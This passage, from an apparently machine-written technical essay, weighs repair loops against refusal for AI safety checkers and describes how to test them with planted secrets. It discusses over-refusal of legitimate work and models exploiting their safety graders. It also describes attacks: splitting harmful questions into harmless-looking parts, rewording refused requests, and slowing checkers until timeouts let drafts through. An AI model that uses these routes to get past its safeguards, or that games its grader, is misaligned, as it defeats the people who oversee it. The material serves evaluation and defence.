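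Per-user limits work poorly against planted text because it uses up the victim's allowance instead of the attacker's. The cousin's calendar entry, for example, would count against Nora's limit. The service could instead record which sources were in the checker's input each time a check overran, and stop reading a source after several overruns. An attacker could then get a document that somebody else needs blocked by adding such text to it, so a person should be able to restore the source.

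Early refusal avoids repairs that are unlikely to succeed. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, observes that retries help with temporary failures but waste effort when the cause stays the same. Rerunning a check makes sense if a network fault interrupted it, but if two drafts fail for the same reason, another rewrite may well fail too. PolicyMem's evidence scores could help a developer detect when the cause has stayed the same, because a policy whose score barely falls after a rewrite probably still applies to the new draft.

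Stopping early would do little harm to ordinary users. In PolicyMem's tests, a limit of one repair would have turned fewer than one in 100 flagged answers into unnecessary refusals. The limit would also give the checker fewer chances to miss a harmful draft. In the token-use example, it would cut the maximum for an ordinary request from 2,400 tokens to 1,200. With long checks, the maximum would fall from 10,000 tokens to 5,000. That is still more than eight times what a clean request uses, so early refusal has to be combined with a limit on the length of each check.

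## When to repair, when to refuse, and how to test the loop

Repair makes sense only when the rewriter can separate the harmful part of an answer from a legitimate request and a missed fragment would do little damage. The loop should refuse when the whole request is harmful or when a single miss would do grave harm. For example, a page of good advice might contain one dangerous sentence that is easy to cut, but the loop should still refuse if missing that sentence once could kill someone.

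The retry formula gives a rough idea of how much damage is acceptable. A draft has a chance of (1 − h)(1 − f) of being harmless and passing the checker, and a chance of hm of being harmful and passing. Drawing another draft does more good than harm on average as long as

damage / benefit < (1 − h)(1 − f) / (hm)

Damage is the harm from delivering one harmful answer, and benefit is the good from delivering a harmless answer instead of a refusal. The checker in the earlier example misses 2% of harmful drafts and rejects 5% of harmless ones. With that checker, the limit is about 4,700 when a request produces a harmful draft 1% of the time, but only about 5 when it does so 90% of the time.

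A developer can't observe h directly, but a flagged first draft suggests that it is high. In the earlier mix of traffic, where one request in 100 comes from an attacker, about 13% of second drafts are harmful. Drawing a second draft is then worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 330 times as bad as an unhelpful one. Spoiling a party is surely below that limit, but helping someone build a weapon is far above it.

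### Three requests

| Request | Can the rewriter separate the harm? | Damage from a missed fragment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to a colleague, with an insult in the draft | Yes | Slight | Repair |
| Whether a pregnant patient can take aspirin | Partly | Possibly serious | Repair the general information, leave the decision to a clinician |
| Complete instructions for a weapon that could kill many people | No | Grave | Refuse at the first flag |

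Deleting the insult from the email leaves the mention of the missed deadline and the request for a new date, which is all the user needed. If the checker overlooks a sneer, the user can still remove it before sending.

In the aspirin question from Nasarian and colleagues, the patient is six months pregnant. An ordinary model's answer advises her to consult her healthcare provider and adds that low doses may be recommended in some situations, such as a risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy), but regular or high doses usually are not. Nasarian and colleagues rate this answer as high-risk because it ignores her individual circumstances. CareGuardAI's answer states only that aspirin has specific uses and possible risks, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife.

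The cautious answer also leaves out the point about pre-eclampsia, even though that point agrees with the clinical guidelines the researchers cite. The omission could worry a patient whose doctor has already prescribed aspirin for that reason. A better repair would remove any advice on whether she should take aspirin, or how much, and keep the explanation of why the answer depends on the patient. Asking her a question may help even more than rewriting. CareGuardAI has a component that does this before the model writes anything, using multiple-choice questions on topics such as medical history and symptom severity.

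Every correct detail in a response to the weapon request contributes to the harm, so a rewriter that tries to preserve useful content has nothing it should keep. The loop should send the fixed refusal without attempting a repair.

Developers can apply the rule by deciding in advance which policies allow repair and applying the strictest policy when a draft breaks several. This works only if the loop identifies the right policies. Bei and colleagues scored how well PolicyMem ranked the policies that an unsafe answer had broken. It averaged 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.30 to 0.59 for three general-purpose models. When they added a new set of policies without labelled examples, PolicyMem's detection of unsafe answers reached 92% of the fully trained level, but its score for naming the right policy was only 0.27. With 50 examples per policy, that score rose to 93% of the fully trained level.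 Until a loop has such examples, refusal is the safer default, because the loop may detect that an answer is unsafe without identifying whether the broken policy allows repair.

### The case for repair

Refusals often block legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of task but varied the target's biological risk. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

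Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the riskiest prompts from benign ones, and found that models that refused more often were not necessarily better at it. Grok 4.20 did this best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions on this measure and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. The researchers infer from this that the refusals came from the provider's access path rather than from the models' own reasoning. If so, many of them are the kind of guardrail refusal that a repair loop is meant to replace.

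Needless refusals are especially damaging for agents. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every task in a protein-design workflow.

Many refused requests are also close to a harmless one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reworded 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models stopped refusing in 263 cases. A repair loop could offer that explanation without making the user guess how to ask for it. However, Jordan did not measure whether a reader could still extract something usable from the explanations.

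It can also be hard to tell whether a response should be repaired or refused. Jordan had two AI classifiers from different companies decide whether a fully cooperative answer would give the user something usable or only an opinion or explanation. The classifiers agreed on 75.9% of 399 borderline cases, in which a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A loop that relied on one such classifier to choose between repair and refusal would therefore make a fair number of disputable choices.

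Rewriting the output may cause fewer needless refusals than adding warnings to the input. Si and colleagues tested eight ways to make models safer without retraining. Methods that change the input reduced unsafe behaviour but increased needless refusals. Methods that act on the output, which include iterative rewriting, made models only modestly safer, but usually with little loss of usefulness.

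### The case for refusal

A fixed refusal leaves Nora nothing to recover or combine. It is also easier to verify, because a developer can compare it with the stored text, while checking a repair means working out what a reader could learn from it.

Partial answers create more opportunities for harm even if each one is fairly safe. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines the leakage rate as the share of answers offering an alternative that are still unsafe. If that rate is 5% and a system offers alternatives in 20% of its answers to harmful requests, 1% of its answers to those requests will be unsafe alternatives. If it offers alternatives in 80% at the same leakage rate, that figure quadruples to 4%.

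A user can still come back and ask for less after a refusal. Jordan's main experiment measured how often models complied with a smaller version of a request they had refused. The smaller requests asked for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. Claude Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% when asked directly to 1.7% after a refusal.

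When the refused requests came from public safety tests, however, the refusal did not make any model significantly more compliant afterwards. Most of these requests asked for something usable. This result favours refusing dangerous requests, but Jordan tried only one smaller request after each refusal and did not search for a successful attack.

### Training the model to give safe partial answers

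Developers can train the main model not to write harmful drafts instead of repairing them afterward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, give only general information when details would be dangerous, and refuse when even a partial answer would be unsafe, suggesting an alternative where it can.

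The older approach trained models to judge the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues compare two questions about setting off fireworks that ask for the same information in different words. The older model o3 fully answered the innocent-sounding version and refused the other. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the innocent-sounding version and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturers' data. This should make it harder to get a dangerous answer by toning down the request.

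During training, one grader scores how safe an answer is, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. (This h is unrelated to the chance of a harmful draft.) The model's reward is

r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer gets no credit, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. So the best strategy is usually to help as much as the policy allows.

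OpenAI tested this on two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training, and the other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
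| Test model, trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an AI grader judged that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair is better evidence about the training itself. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, except that it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

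This training avoids some of the repair loop's problems. If the model never writes the dangerous details, no rewriter has to remove them, and they can't appear on a screen or in a log. Users also don't wait for repeated drafts, and attackers can't trigger those drafts to use up the service's computing power.

Other problems arise during training instead. The model can learn to exploit the safety grader's mistakes, just as a rewriter can exploit its checker's. The reward can also favour a small violation. Suppose a safe partial answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a more detailed one scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.60 and 0.72, so training favours the answer that breaks the policy slightly. These scores are invented, but Yuan and colleagues give low-severity violations intermediate safety scores.

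A partial answer can still contain some harmful content, whether a rewriter or the main model wrote it. GPT-5 had been trained to give safe completions when Brown and colleagues tested it, and it was still vulnerable to harmful questions split into smaller ones. Safe completions therefore leave this mosaic problem largely unsolved, and Yuan and colleagues did not test them against an adaptive attacker.

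The two approaches can work together. A model with this training should write fewer harmful drafts, which lowers h in the retry formula. An attacker will look for requests where the training fails, so a developer still needs to test the combined system.

### Planting secrets and trying to extract them

The developer can turn Nora's party into a test by inventing a few hundred families, each with a surprise party and its own six facts, and putting those facts in the relatives' private messages. The names, times and places vary at random, so a tester can't guess one family's facts from another's. Nobody is harmed if a secret gets out, and the developer can count the leaks exactly because they know every fact.

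Wahi recommends planting cases that raise an alarm if they succeed, and hiding some data from anything that proposes changes. Here, an invented host's name appears only in the private messages, so its presence in an answer is an alarm that needs no AI judge. The developer should also reserve some of the families for the final test and never use them to tune the checker or the rewriter.

A tester then plays Nora. The tester can be a person, an AI model or both, and should know how the loop works and see everything a real user would, including delays and notices. It should be free to reword questions, return after a refusal, ask for less and open a new account, most of which a fixed list of questions would miss. The tester attacks the complete service, with any separate final checker switched on, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their layered safeguards. Some runs should also slow the checker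 down to see whether a timeout lets drafts through.

Afterwards, an independent reader receives all the answers that the tester collected about one family and tries to state the six facts. The reader also needs Nora's background, such as where she learned to row, but must not see the discarded drafts or the checker's verdicts. A second reader gets the background without the answers, to show how much Nora could have guessed anyway. The score is

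(facts stated correctly with the answers − facts stated correctly without them) / 6

If the readers get four facts and one fact right, the answers gave away 3/6.

The reader should come from a different model family than the checker, and people should check a sample of the reader's work. In a small check of this kind, Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with 91% of the verdicts on which two AI judges had agreed. The score should also record partial leaks. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) used a four-level scale on 3,312 test cases with three leading models, and found that the simple attack success rate, 22.6%, understated how vulnerable the models were.

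A test that finds no leaks must be large to show that leaks are rare. If no secret leaks from 200 families, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 families without a leak. Even then, the result applies only to testers about as skilled as the ones the developer used.

Party secrets also differ from dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training, and models have no special training to refuse questions about parties. The test can reveal weaknesses in the loop, but a good score doesn't prove that the loop is safe for questions about biology. Developers need specialists and restricted tests to assess that.

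### Why scores for the parts are not enough

Suppose a checker catches 98% of leaking drafts, and a rewriter removes every leaked fact from 95% of the flagged drafts. If the checker also caught 98% of the rewriter's failures, a loop with one repair would leak in about 2.1% of these cases. But those failures are likely to be subtle hints, and the checker might miss 60% of them. The loop would then leak in about 4.9% of cases, although neither component's score on its usual test had changed.

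A good rewriter also achieves nothing when the checker fails to trigger it. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, found that rewriting stopped 103 of 104 hidden messages when it always ran, but only one when a detector set for few false alarms had to trigger it. Hidden messages depend on particular word choices, which a paraphrase tends to disturb, so always-on rewriting may not work as well on openly harmful answers. A repair loop for those answers still depends on its checker to trigger the rewrite.

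Rewriting every answer would remove that dependence. It would also alter harmless answers and, based on the earlier figures, increase the tokens used for an ordinary request from 600 to 1,100. That might be acceptable for an assistant that protects one narrow secret, but probably not for a general chatbot.

Tests of jailbreaks have often had the opposite gap. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that earlier studies examined models alone and neglected the filters that usually surround them in practice. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, separately measure the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the share that get a harmful answer from the whole system. An attack can pass the guardrail and still fail because the model refuses.

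The overall result doesn't show which part of the system provided the protection. *ChannelGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for groups of AI agents, reports that a system using Llama leaked nothing in 90 attacks, with or without the defence. The model handled all 90 safely by itself when the defence was off, while the added filters dealt with all 90 when it was on. A developer who looked only at the leaks might replace the model without realising that it had been providing the protection. The end-to-end test should log what each stage did and use those logs to explain the overall score.

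### Wrong repairs, cost and delay

A loop could score perfectly on keeping secrets by removing every mention of weekends. To catch this, the developer should include some invented families with no party. Nora asks the same questions in these families, but the right answer about Saturday may well be that the boathouse is free. The developer counts how often the loop changes or refuses a harmless answer and checks whether the change removes something useful.

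Delay should be measured with a similar comparison. Wang and colleagues subtract the model's response time without its guardrail from its response time with it. An average can hide how long repairs take, because most requests never need one. Nasarian and colleagues report an average of about 13.8 seconds per query for CareGuardAI, but its repair loop rarely ran on one of their benchmarks, so that figure gives little idea of how long a patient waits when the loop runs. A developer should report the time and computation used for repaired answers separately, along with response times for the slowest few per cent of all requests.

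The demand on people's time also matters, because a loop that passes every difficult case to a person may be safe but automates very little. The minimum set of measurements in *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, includes the retry rate, the share of cases sent to human reviewers and the time it takes to resolve them.

Finally, the developer should run the same test with repair switched off, so that every flagged answer becomes a refusal. Suppose repair raises the number of useful answers from 40 to 85 in every 100 requests, and the number that leak a secret from one to four. That is 45 more useful answers and three more leaks, so repair is worthwhile only if a leak does less than 15 times as much harm as a useful answer does good. Repair easily meets that condition when the request is for a rude email, but fails it when the request involves a weapon. For medical requests,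 the developer would need separate figures for each kind of question, because general information about aspirin carries very different risks from advice on a dose.
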